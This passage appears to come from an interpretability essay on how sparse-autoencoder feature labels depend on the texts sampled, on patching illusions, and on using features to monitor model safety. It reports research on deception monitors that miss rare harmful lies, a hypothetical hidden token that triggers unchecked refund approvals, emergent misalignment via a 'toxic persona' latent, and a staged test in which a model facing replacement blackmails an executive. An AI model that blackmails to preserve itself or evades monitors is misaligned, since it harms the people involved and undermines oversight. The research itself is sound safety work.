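The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12B version of Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4B version. Qwen3 14B showed the opposite-day flip, but it answered the consciousness questions too poorly for the researchers to test the rest. It made little difference whether Gemma had written its side of the conversation or the researchers had pasted it in. Fiction had much less effect, and the direction barely changed after the model had written a story about a civilisation inside the sun. In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the direction flipped back and forth as the speaker changed.

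Lampinen and colleagues think the model may be playing whatever role the conversation suggests. If so, the direction might have one meaning throughout, and "true according to the character the model is playing" might be a better label for it than "factual". This label fits the general questions, since someone who believes in chakras can still know that sound does not travel through a vacuum. It also fits the stories, because an author doesn't have to believe them. Isolated questions could not separate the two labels, since the only character in them is an ordinary assistant. The new label is still a guess, and the researchers tried only a few conversations. They also read the activations after the answer had appeared, so they could not test whether this direction caused it.

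They did steer with a related direction, taken from just before the answer. With no earlier conversation, this made the model more likely to answer "yes". It also worked as expected after the consciousness conversation, but after the chakra conversation it made "no" more likely. So success in one long conversation does not guarantee success in another.

Shifts like these are a particular problem for SAEs, which treat each position in a text separately. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (*Priors in Time*, 2025) show that standard SAE training amounts to assuming that the latents active at one token are independent of those active at earlier tokens, and that the number needed stays about the same throughout a text. In the models they measured, the previous 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variation in a token's activations, and activations became more complex as the text went on. The length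 of the texts in a sample therefore matters as well as their subject. Tian and colleagues followed common practice and collected examples from sequences of 128 tokens, which are too short to reach the tenth turn of a long conversation.

### Four candidate samples

David Lewis's criteria for choosing a population do not settle which sample to use, because texts do not belong to species. The choice has to depend on what the label is for. Suppose again that, when the rare token appears, u makes the model approve a refund without checking the order.

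| Sample | What it makes typical of h | Who would want it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training text | Refund requests quoted in forums, novels and manuals | Researchers who want to describe a model before they know its use |
| Deployment traffic | Refund requests from real customers | The company that runs the service |
| Text chosen for one task | Whatever the person who chose it put in | An auditor with a specific question |
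| Contexts weighted by potential harm | Unchecked approvals, if they cost enough | A safety team |

Pre-training text is easy to share, and laboratories can easily compare labels based on it. It is also a natural choice for those who think that training fixes a feature's function, at least for features that later training did not change. But it contains few conversations with an assistant, which make up most of the text a chat model processes in use.

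Deployment traffic avoids that mismatch. A label that fits a feature's behavior on this traffic will usually predict how the feature behaves on the next customer's request. However, there is no traffic before release, and customers may not want researchers to read their messages. The mix of requests also changes over time, and an attacker can change it on purpose.

A researcher who chooses text for a task can include as many examples of a rare situation as they want. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found their "AI self-disclaimer" latents by comparing a model's answers to 20 introspective questions, such as what fascinates it, with its answers to 20 practical requests, such as for recipes. This was a sensible way to find latents involved in how a model talks about itself, but it leaves open whether the same latents have another function in legal documents or computer code, because neither group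 of prompts contains any.

Weighting by harm multiplies how often a kind of context occurs by how much damage a mistake there would do. Suppose a mistake costs one cent in an ordinary refund request and 500 dollars in a request with the rare token. Among 10,000 active contexts, the ordinary ones then have a total weight of about 100 dollars and the single rare one has a weight of 500. The rare context makes up 83% of the total, so it largely determines the label. This is useful to a safety team, but someone has to estimate the damage first and know that the token exists. A team that has never seen u become active on that token has no reason to assign the context such a high weight.

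### How large a sample has to be

Suppose a fraction p of a feature's active contexts are of some unusual kind. A random sample of n active contexts misses all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one, that probability must be no more than 0.05, which gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. For a kind of context that makes up 1 in 100, the sample needs about 300 contexts. For 1 in 10,000, as with the rare token, it needs about 30,000, and for 1 in a million it needs about 3 million. The same rule works in reverse. A researcher who has read 1,000 random contexts and found no exceptions can be 95% confident only that exceptions make up less than about 0.3%. In a service that handles 10 million refund requests a month, that would still allow up to 30,000 exceptions.

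These figures count only active contexts. If h is active in one text in a thousand, collecting 30,000 active contexts means running the model on 30 million texts. A single example is also a poor basis for a label, and a 95% chance of getting at least ten examples of the rare token requires a sample of about 157,000 active contexts.

Rare features cause the same problem as rare contexts. Tian and colleagues searched 2 million tokens and dropped every latent with fewer than 15 active examples. By the same arithmetic, a latent must be active on at least 1 token in about 91,000 to have a 95% chance of passing. This assumes the examples are independent, but they seldom are, since a latent for an unusual subject may be active many times in one document and nowhere else. They excluded 79% of the latents in their largest SAEs, partly because latents had too few active examples and partly because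 many were not active on shortened versions of their own examples.

Even a very large sample will miss a context that its source never contains. A billion tokens of web text will not include a secret trigger that somebody planted during fine-tuning and never published, or a conversation format that a company invented last week. By drawing a larger sample from the same source, researchers become more confident about that source but learn nothing about contexts outside it. To study those contexts, they need text from another source, text written for the purpose, or a method that does not rely on sampling.

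### Applying a label to another population

Any label depends on a sample, so it makes sense to state the sample along with the label. Joshi and colleagues propose something similar for interpretability claims in general. They ask researchers to specify an estimand, the exact quantity that would answer their question, and the class of interventions the claim covers. An average effect, for instance, is always taken over a particular set of prompts. For h, a full statement might be: "Across active contexts in last month's customer messages, setting h to zero reduces politeness by 1.0003 units on average." This is harder to remember than "refund request", but a reader can tell what evidence would contradict it.

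In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for them. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. These claims often generalized from a single body of text. Verbs such as "encodes" can mean several things, so some researchers may have meant no more than they had shown.

Stating the population also makes it possible to ask when a result will hold in another one. Statisticians call this transportability. In simple cases, a researcher can divide contexts into kinds, measure the effect in each kind, and use the new population's proportions:

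average effect in the new population = Σ (share of kind k in the new population) × (effect in kind k)

If a share p of h's active contexts contain the rare token, ablating h reduces politeness by 1 + 3p units on average and u by 2p. In the original traffic, p is 0.0001. If fraudsters raise p to 0.5, the average reductions become 2.5 and 1. The researcher can calculate this without a new experiment. The effect on u, which looked like noise in the original traffic, would then be easy to see.

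The calculation relies on two conditions. Contexts of one kind must show the same effect in both populations, and the first population must contain every kind found in the second. The chakra conversation breaks the first condition if a researcher sorts contexts only by the question asked, since the same question gives opposite results before and after the conversation. The token without a refund request breaks the second condition because it never occurs in the original traffic, so there is no measured effect to include in the sum. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing whether criteria like these can predict which prompts an edit will work on before anyone edits the model. That would be more useful than explaining the failures later, but it is still a proposal.

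### Noticing unfamiliar inputs

An analyst who cannot sample every context may at least be able to notice when an input is unlike the sample behind the labels. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tried this with image classifiers. They trained SAEs on several layers and stored the average latent activity for each class of training image, such as a breed of dog. For a new image, they took the class that the classifier predicted and computed, in each layer,

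s = (z · μ) / (|z| |μ|)

where z lists the activity of the latents for the new image and μ is the stored average. They then averaged s over the layers and treated images with a low average as unfamiliar.

With a vision transformer, one of two types of classifier tested, the method scored familiar images higher than unfamiliar ones 92.4% of the time, averaged over eight sets of unfamiliar images. The best of seven older methods did so 89.4% of the time. With the other type of classifier, the lead was only 0.3 percentage points. Results also varied widely between the eight sets. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the transformer version wrongly accepted 3.5% of handwritten digits but 83.8% of the images in the hardest set.

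The study also tested labels directly. A vision-language model labelled each latent based on the 25 training images that activated it most. Karmacharya and colleagues then checked whether the labels of a new image's active latents matched what the image showed. The labels matched familiar images better than unfamiliar ones, as one would expect if a label is reliable mainly within the sample that produced it.

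Reconstruction error is an unreliable warning sign, because an SAE can reconstruct activations well while its old labels no longer fit. Galichin and colleagues found that SAEs for base models left only 7 to 8 percentage points more of the variation unexplained in chat models, even though the refusal-related latents were almost entirely different. In a small artificial network, however, *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that an SAE's reconstructions and explanations both get steadily worse as the inputs move away from its training data.

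A feature that rarely activates on unfamiliar negative examples is not necessarily reliable. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out that such a detector may also miss many real examples of its concept, and that training an SAE to reconstruct activations guarantees nothing about its latents outside the training data.

The similarity score can miss unusually high values of units like h, because dividing by |z| removes the overall size of the activity. If h were the only active latent in its layer, s would be 1 both at a plain refund request and when the rare token raised h to 4. To catch the second context, an analyst would also have to record the range of values that h normally takes.

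## What unusual wiring and artificial interventions show

A researcher can set a unit to a value it would never take on any text. In the toy network, where h = ReLU(x₁ + 3·x₂) and u = ReLU(h − 2), h is 0, 1 or 4 on every text that occurs, so u never exceeds 2. Setting h to 10 raises u to 8. This effect follows from the weights, but no input causes it, so it is unclear whether it is part of h's function.

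Some interventions are more artificial than others:

| Value given to h in an ordinary refund request | u | Where h has this value without intervention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Texts with no refund request |
| 3 | 1 | The rare token without a refund request, which never occurs |
| 4 | 2 | Refund requests with the rare token |
| 10 | 8 | Nowhere |

The first row is ordinary ablation, which sets h to zero. Zero is a normal value for h, but not in a text that contains a refund request, so even ablation creates a combination that no text produces. Researchers can't always avoid such combinations, but they are often harmless. For example, ablating h reduces politeness by exactly the amount h was contributing. Problems arise when the rest of the network reacts to the combination in a way it otherwise wouldn't, which can create an effect that the feature doesn't normally have or hide one that it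 does.

### Dormant paths

Suppose a layer's state consists of two numbers, p and q. The number p is 1 if the text contains a refund request and 0 if not, but no later layer uses it. The politeness of the reply depends on q, which is 0 for every text. If a researcher copies the whole state from a refund request, (1, 0), into a text without one, (0, 0), only p changes, so the reply is no more polite.

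Now suppose the researcher patches only along the diagonal direction d = (1, 1)/√2. The two states differ by (1, 0), and the part of this difference that lies along d is

((1, 0) · d) d = (1/√2) · (1, 1)/√2 = (½, ½)

The patched state is therefore (½, ½), and politeness rises by ½, even though nothing in the network connects refund requests to politeness. The direction d correlates with refund requests because of p and affects the reply because of q. So d behaves as we would expect the network's refund feature to behave, in that its activity distinguishes refund requests from other texts and patching it changes the reply.

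*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) described this problem and called directions like p disconnected and directions like q dormant. The problem could also affect SAE latents. If an SAE described the state (1, 0) as the sum of two latents, one along (1, 1) and one along (1, −1), ablating the first would leave (½, −½) and reduce politeness by ½. Training an SAE discourages this split, because a single latent along (1, 0) needs a total activity of 1, while the pair needs about 1.41. But training a real SAE involves compromises among many texts, so it may not always produce the simpler description.

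Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences that name two people, repeat one of the names, and should end with the other. For example, if Mary and John visit a shop and John hands milk to someone, the right answer is "Mary". To look for directions that carry the order of the two names, the researchers used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the answer in the desired way. They measured how far each patch reduced the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names. A reduction of 100% leaves the model with no preference between the two names on average.

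| What they patched | Layer of neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Patching one direction in the layer of neurons had a large effect, even though patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of the effect. In the residual stream, the three results were much closer together, and the researchers believe the model really uses the direction they found there. They also replaced the neuron layer's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect, so such an effect need not reflect anything the layer has learned.

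Dormant paths may also explain why earlier researchers could change a model's answer about where the Eiffel Tower is by making a small change to one layer's weights, even in layers where causal tracing found no sign of the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that in many layers such an edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention along one direction, and that this intervention stops working without its disconnected part. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the layer stored the fact.

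### Whether the effect is an illusion

One could also say that the layer in the two-number example has two genuine refund features whose effects always cancel, since patching along (1, −1)/√2 reduces politeness by ½. Makelov and colleagues admit that they can't rule this out for GPT-2, but they find it unlikely. They argue that nearly every neuron layer between two parts of a network that exchange information should contain such a direction, and that it would be surprising if all those layers took part in the task.

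Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They regard these effects as facts about how networks distribute information, which a good method should discover. Their main argument concerns a toy network that Makelov and colleagues had used as an illustration. It turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and computes the output 2·h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Because h₂ is always 0, the output normally depends only on h₃. But patching from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 along the direction h₁ + h₂ changes the hidden values to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 5, the same output as patching h₃.

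Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't separate h₃'s own direction, which everybody considers genuine, from the suspicious sum of h₁ and h₂ in this network, but not for the reason they give. They remove the disconnected part of h₃'s direction and find that patching along the remainder raises the output only to 1.8, so the test would reject the genuine direction. That result depends on the remainder being shorter than 1. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and rescaling the remainder to that length returns the output to 5. The same happens for the sum of h₁ and h₂, because the output responds to only one direction, (0, 2, 1), and both remainders lie along it. The properly scaled test therefore accepts both directions. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the layer's output has 768 dimensions.

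Wu and colleagues also object to measuring success by the gap between logits, since the learned direction in the neuron layer changed only 4.2% of the model's answers. If the probability of the right name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measure would show a reduction of about 50%, but the answer would stay the same. Makelov and colleagues defended the measure in their original paper by arguing that several components often share a task, so a component that closes half the gap matters even if it can't change the answer alone. Their defense seems right when the question is what a component contributes. Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to one of the experiments on facts, which trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may show only that a patch can force a chosen answer. The experiment on names avoided this problem by testing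 on new names and sentence templates.

Both sides accept that a patch can have effects that do not occur in normal runs, but they disagree about whether these effects are evidence of how the model works. Normal runs should matter more for labeling a feature, because someone who reads the label "refund request" expects the feature to affect replies without a researcher's intervention.

### Comparing a direction with the whole state

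Later work has tried to avoid dormant paths. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides activations into subspaces whose activities are as independent as possible, without selecting them for their effect on the output. In the two-number example, activity along the two diagonals always rises together, so this method would favour p and q instead.

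*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proposes comparing every learned direction with a patch of the whole state at the same place, because a whole-state patch requires no choice of direction. The comparison also reveals exaggerated effects. If politeness depended on p + q, patching the whole state would raise it by 1, while patching along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) would raise it by 1.207. Patching the rest of the state would lower it by 0.207. A larger effect therefore does not show that a direction isolates the concept better.

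Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the effects of learned directions and whole states at 18,221 places in six small language models. They had trained the directions to produce the desired answer. The learned direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole state at 16,489 places. At 4,300 places, the learned direction had a significant positive effect but the whole state did not, even when they patched the whole state together with another part of the same layer. Most of those effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the entire input. When they instead trained directions to match the effect of the whole state, most of the excess over the whole state's effect disappeared.

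In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a film review that contained the word "cherished". Patching the whole state at that word in layer 10 moved the answer 9% as far as replacing the review did, while patching the learned direction moved it 86% as far. When the researchers held the model's later attention fixed, patching the learned direction also moved the answer only 9% as far. So most of its effect depended on changing the model's later attention, including attention to that word.

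Patching the whole state is also somewhat unnatural, because it combines part of one run with the rest of another. In Pythia-410m, patching just two words of a review in this way moved the answer about 20% further than replacing the whole review. The comparison also measures only net effects, so two features that cancelled each other would look the same as no feature. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), as Tanyel and Ayvaz describe it, distinguishes harmless unnatural states, which leave the model's behaviour unchanged, from those that activate hidden paths. By that standard, a state's effects matter more than whether it is unusual.

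### Backup heads and self-repair

Other parts of the network can also compensate for what an intervention removes. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small completes the sentences about Mary and John. Three attention heads, which they called name movers, copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence. But when they replaced the output of all three with its average over sentences with unrelated names, the gap between the logits fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying.

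Before the intervention, four of the eight backup heads studied closely resembled name movers, two copied both names equally, one copied the first mention of John, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. So "backup head" describes what these heads did after the intervention better than what they did before it.

A backup unit can make ablation seriously misleading. Suppose the toy network also contains

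b = ReLU(x₁ − h)

and that b makes the reply more polite in the same way as h. On every natural text h is at least as large as x₁, so b is always 0.

| Units removed | Politeness, ordinary refund request | Politeness, request with the rare token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 |
| h | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 4 |
| h and b | 0 | 0 |

Removing h now has no effect on the reply to an ordinary request, because b rises to 1. When the rare token is present, removing h lowers politeness by 3 units. A researcher who relied on ablation would conclude that h affects politeness only when that token is present, and would miss its typical role. Holding b at its natural value of 0 while ablating h would reveal that role, but the researcher would first have to suspect that something like b exists.

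Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for compensation in ordinary text. They compared what an attention head adds directly to the logit of the right next token with what happens to that logit when they replace the head's output with its output on unrelated text:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and replacing its output reduces the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Self-repair occurred in several families of models, especially in later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes it was larger than the head's original contribution, so replacing the head's output improved the prediction.

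Some of this compensation is a by-product of arithmetic. Before the final step, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, S. Removing a head often makes the residual stream smaller, which scales up everything that remains. If S′ is the size after the intervention and no other component reacts, the change in the logit is

(S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in the head's direct effect

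Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S is 2% larger than S′. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.02 · 15 − 1.02 · 0.5 = −0.21 instead of −0.5, so the rescaling offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that this mechanism accounts for up to 30% of self-repair. They also found neurons that normally cancel part of what a head adds. If a head adds 1 and these neurons subtract 0.7, removing the head also stops the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. Neither mechanism requires a backup component that takes over when the head is removed.

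### One function or two

Genuine backup could be a second function that a head acquires when others fail, or part of a single function. Rushing and Nanda offer some evidence for a single function. In more general text, the backup heads sometimes move names without any intervention. They also begin to do so when researchers give them the state that the name movers normally receive. Perhaps an earlier part of the model signals that a name needs to be moved, the first suitable head moves it, and that head then signals that the name has been moved. On this account, a backup head's role is always to move the name if no earlier head has done so. Ablating the name movers creates a condition that also occurs in some ordinary texts.

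The account is speculative, and Rushing and Nanda mention evidence against it, such as that some common types of head do not seem to have backups. But it suggests a useful test for effects that researchers see only after an intervention, which is to search for natural texts that put the feature in the same situation. Finding such texts would support the view that the feature has a single conditional role. The toy unit b would fail the test because no text activates it.

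Wang and colleagues require a complete account of a circuit to cover compensation, so it must match the model both normally and after researchers remove the same parts from each. Their example is a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and needs only one to succeed. An account of one circuit would predict the model's answers perfectly but omit the other circuit. This is a good argument for including parts that are already at work, as four of the backup heads may be, but it is less convincing for b, which does nothing until someone damages the network. Their own circuit failed the hardest version of the test. Removing some sets of heads affected the circuit and the model differently, by up to 87% of the original gap between the logits.

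### Relevance, role and organisation

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* distinguishes three claims that researchers often conflate. A component is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour. Its causal role is the operation it performs. A mechanism's organisation is how these roles depend on each other. In the toy network with b, removing h alone does not show that h is relevant to ordinary replies. Removing h and b together shows that at least one of them matters. Only the whole table shows that either can support an ordinary reply and that b depends on h.

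In the paper's example from neuroscience, suddenly silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song immediately. If the region is permanently damaged, the birds sing badly for a while and then recover. The first result suggests that the region is necessary for singing and the second that it is not. According to the paper, sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits that receive signals from the region, so the immediate effect does not isolate what the region itself was doing.

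Ablation resembles sudden silencing, because later layers receive a state that may never have occurred in training and cannot adapt to it. A closer equivalent of permanent damage would be to remove a feature, train the model further and see whether the behaviour returns. A full recovery would show that the model can perform the task without the feature, but the feature might still have contributed before it was removed, since the further training could have built a replacement.

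In another of the paper's examples, a mouse waits to make a movement while neurons on both sides of its motor cortex prepare for it. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to normal, but when they silenced both, activity did not recover before the wait ended. Each side can apparently maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Neither experiment alone could have established this, just as no single row of the toy table is enough.

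### SAEs with random parts

A feature may also come from the researchers' tools rather than from the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B while fixing some of each SAE's parts at random values. These SAEs should do much worse than fully trained ones on any test that shows whether an SAE has found the model's own features.

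In one causal test, the researchers tried to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its output about the language spoken in Paris. They trained a mask that selected which latents to copy from the activations for "Tokyo". The score averaged success in changing the chosen fact and success in leaving others alone. An ordinary SAE scored about 0.72. An SAE whose directions had to stay close to their random starting values scored 0.73, and up to 0.78 when more latents could be active. When the directions were random and fixed, the score was between 0.57 and 0.62.

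The first comparison is less damaging than it sounds. The directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, but that leaves room for a learned component up to 0.6 times as long as the whole direction. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a latent could still point towards a real feature far more closely than a random direction would. The completely random directions are a better test, but their score should be compared with the score for copying nothing, which would be about 0.5 because every fact would stay unchanged. Measured from that baseline, random directions achieved roughly a third to a half of the ordinary SAE's improvement.

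That is still a substantial share for directions that contain nothing learned from the model. The SAE for Gemma had 73,728 latents, and the mask could combine any that were useful. Success shows that the model responds to the combination, but not that it uses any of the latents separately. Testing the labels did not reveal the problem either, since the restricted SAE scored about 0.88 on a test of whether labels predict activity, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary one.

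Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial data from 3,200 known directions, some active much more often than others. Three of the four SAE types they tested recovered only 7% to 9% of these directions, mostly the most frequently active ones, even though the SAEs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. The researchers present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a rejection of SAEs. To claim that a latent belongs to the model, a researcher should at least show that it does better than a latent with random parts, and preferably that it reappears when the SAE is retrained.

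### What each position counts as function

The competing views of meaning give different answers about these cases:

| View | u = 8 when h is set to 10 | Backup unit b | A latent with a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical role | Outside h's role | No role | A role, if its causes and effects are regular enough |
| Wiring | Part of h's function | A function | A function in the SAE, but perhaps not in the model |
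| Combined | Outside h's role, though the label still applies | No content | No content, if the state is not natural |
| Training history | A by-product | A function, if training selected it | No function that training gave the model |
| Intended use | No function | A function, if users rely on the backup | A function in a monitoring system that uses it |

The dormant direction is an easier case. Even the wiring view doesn't have to assign the diagonal a refund function, because a full reading of the weights shows that refund requests never change q. A method that reads only the output weights, such as VocabProj, could still label the diagonal "politeness".

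A supporter of the wiring view can distinguish what h does on actual texts from what it would do if set to 10. The weights determine both, but only the first helps explain the model's replies to those texts. This seems the best answer, although it requires the supporter to consult a set of contexts after all. The typical-role view gives the right result for h more directly but has trouble with b, which has an obvious function but never activates naturally. Its supporters could include damaged networks among the contexts, but they would then have to decide how common damage is.

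Wang and colleagues suggest that backup heads arose because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. They did not test this. If they are right, parts were routinely missing while the heads developed, so backup can count as a function in the full sense on the history view. Compensation that comes only from rescaling the residual stream would not count unless training had favoured the rescaling for that effect.

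Random latents are the hardest case for the typical-role view. If one usually responds to refund requests and usually makes replies more polite, the view implies that its content is "refund request", even if the model never uses that direction as a unit. A supporter could accept this and hold that meaningful directions are plentiful and overlap. The combined view avoids this implication by requiring a natural state, and the responses of later layers are some evidence of which states are natural. But those responses count as evidence only if they occur in normal runs, since dormant paths can make later layers respond to almost any direction that combines the right parts.

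## What safety analysis can conclude from a feature's label

An analyst who watches a "deception" feature in a customer-service model can make two mistakes. One is a false alarm, where the analyst wrongly suspects a lie because the feature is active while the model summarises a spy novel. The other is false reassurance, where the analyst trusts a label that holds in ordinary contexts and misses a rare one in which the feature does something else, or in which the model deceives someone while the feature stays inactive. In the toy network, an analyst who relies on a label based on plain refund requests has no warning of the unchecked approvals that follow the rare token.

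False alarms are easier to discover, because somebody investigates the alarm and finds the novel that triggered it. But they can still far outnumber correct alarms. If one reply in 10,000 is deceptive, and a monitor catches 95% of those replies while flagging 1% of honest ones, a million replies will produce 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

A monitor can catch most lies and still miss the most harmful ones. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 lies, of which 990 are white lies and 10 conceal sabotage. A monitor that catches 950 of the white lies and none of the lies about sabotage has caught 95% of the lies but prevented none of the serious harm. A second monitor that catches 850 white lies and all 10 lies about sabotage scores only 86%, so an analyst who compares averages will choose the worse monitor. Testing on more lies in the same proportions would make both figures more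 precise, but the analyst would still make the same choice.

### Knowing about lies and telling them

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to about 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They found latents related to lying, power-seeking, flattery, biological weapons and security holes in code. They warned against reading too much into this, because a model can represent lying, or be capable of it, without lying.

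Some latents responded both to code with security holes and to general discussion of security holes. This is impressive evidence that they represent an abstract concept, but it makes them a poor sign that the model is writing unsafe code, because they could also be active when it reads an article on how to avoid doing so.

Templeton and colleagues tested four latents with simple meanings, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, for what they call specificity. Claude 3 Opus rated how well about 1,000 active examples of each fitted the label, and the strongest activations all fitted well. A "deception" latent that responds to spy novels would also pass this test, since the novels are about deception. An analyst who relies on specificity in this sense can therefore still raise false alarms about the model's own conduct.

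The researchers had more trouble measuring sensitivity, which is how reliably a latent is active on text that fits its label. Tian and colleagues later found low sensitivity in some well-labelled latents. Low sensitivity leads to false reassurance because the latent can be inactive even when the text fits its label.

### Coffee, coffins and poison

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) asked in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* whether labels like these are reliable enough for safety work. They used Llama 3.1 8B and public SAEs with about 32,000 latents for each of the model's 32 layers. They reproduced the basic results. A latent labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and amplifying it changed the drink the model named as its favourite from a margarita to coffee.

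Other labels failed on a few unusual words. A latent labelled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin", and suppressing it made the model write "casket" in a sentence about a funeral. A latent labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences responded to the exposure setting of a camera. A latent for drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", was active on "cup of poison" but not on the word "coffee" alone. A latent labelled as being about climate change was active on nearly 97% of all tokens.

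Similar labels can also make it hard to choose which feature to monitor. Ronge and colleagues found five coffee-related latents in a single layer and wrote ten terms to fit each label. After they rescaled the latents to make them comparable, the matching latent was the most active one for only two of the five sets of terms. An analyst who found five "deception" latents could not safely choose one by its label.

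These are selected examples, so they don't show how often labels fail. Ronge and colleagues argue that even a few easily found failures should worry anyone who wants to use the method in safety-critical settings. This is a good argument against relying on unchecked labels, but a weaker one against relying on labels an analyst has tested, because a short text was enough to reveal most of these failures, and "the letters 'coff'" would have been a good label for the coffin latent.

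They recommend that safety research focus less on what a feature represents and more on how changing it affects the output. They compare this to drug trials, which can establish that a drug works without explaining every step. But a trial's results depend on who takes part, and a drug that is safe for adults may harm children. Similarly, a steering effect measured on questions about drinks may not carry over to a negotiation, so an analyst who follows their advice still has to choose which contexts to test.

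### Characters from fiction

Fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 examples per subject. When a user wanted to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

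To find out why, the researchers, most of them at OpenAI, trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's activations for pre-training text. They compared each latent's average activity on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, then steered the model with each of about 1,000 latents whose activity had risen. They kept the ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour.

The most powerful latent is called "toxic persona". In pre-training text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and suppressing it made such answers rarer in the fine-tuned models. The change in its activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main comparison.

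An analyst who had read only the pre-training examples might have labelled this latent "villains' dialogue" and dismissed it as a source of false alarms. Some of the other nine have labels that sound more harmless, such as "misc. fiction/narration" and "first person narrative". These labels may describe the texts that activate the latents quite accurately, but an analyst could not tell from them that amplifying the latents would make an assistant misbehave.

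The toxic persona latent's meaning need not have changed. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns many characters during pre-training, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the ones who would give such advice. Because these characters also do other bad things, the misbehaviour spreads. If this is right, the latent helps to predict what a villain would say both in a novel and in the assistant's reply, although the consequences are very different when the villain is answering a user.

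Monitoring the latent gave an early warning, because its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad and the model still gave no misaligned answers on the test questions. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health-advice examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. An audit for an unknown problem would be harder, because here the researchers knew which misbehaviour they were looking for, a grader could easily detect it, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. Amplifying the latent produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, so a low reading would be poor evidence that a model's answers were true.

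A model can also become less safe when its helpful features become less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes latents that are related to answering questions and giving advice and can steer a misaligned model back towards good behaviour. Many of these latents have little power to cause misalignment, so a monitor that checks only whether harmful features become active could miss a drop in the activity of the helpful ones.

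Choosing features by their labels creates a similar gap. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) ranks features by how much fine-tuning changes their activity. The researchers then select some by hand, favouring those whose labels mention things like harmful content, manipulation or a mocking tone. This makes a long list manageable, but it could easily exclude a feature labelled "misc. fiction/narration".

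### Desperation and calm

Another set of features got its labels from fiction. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. To get a direction for an emotion, they averaged the model's activations over the stories for that emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text.

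They tested these "emotion vectors" in a staged scenario. The model works as a company's email assistant, learns that another system will soon replace it, and discovers that the executive in charge is having an affair. Each change in the table is 5% of the usual size of the model's activations:

| Steering | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| More "desperate" | 72% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% |
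| More "calm" | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% |

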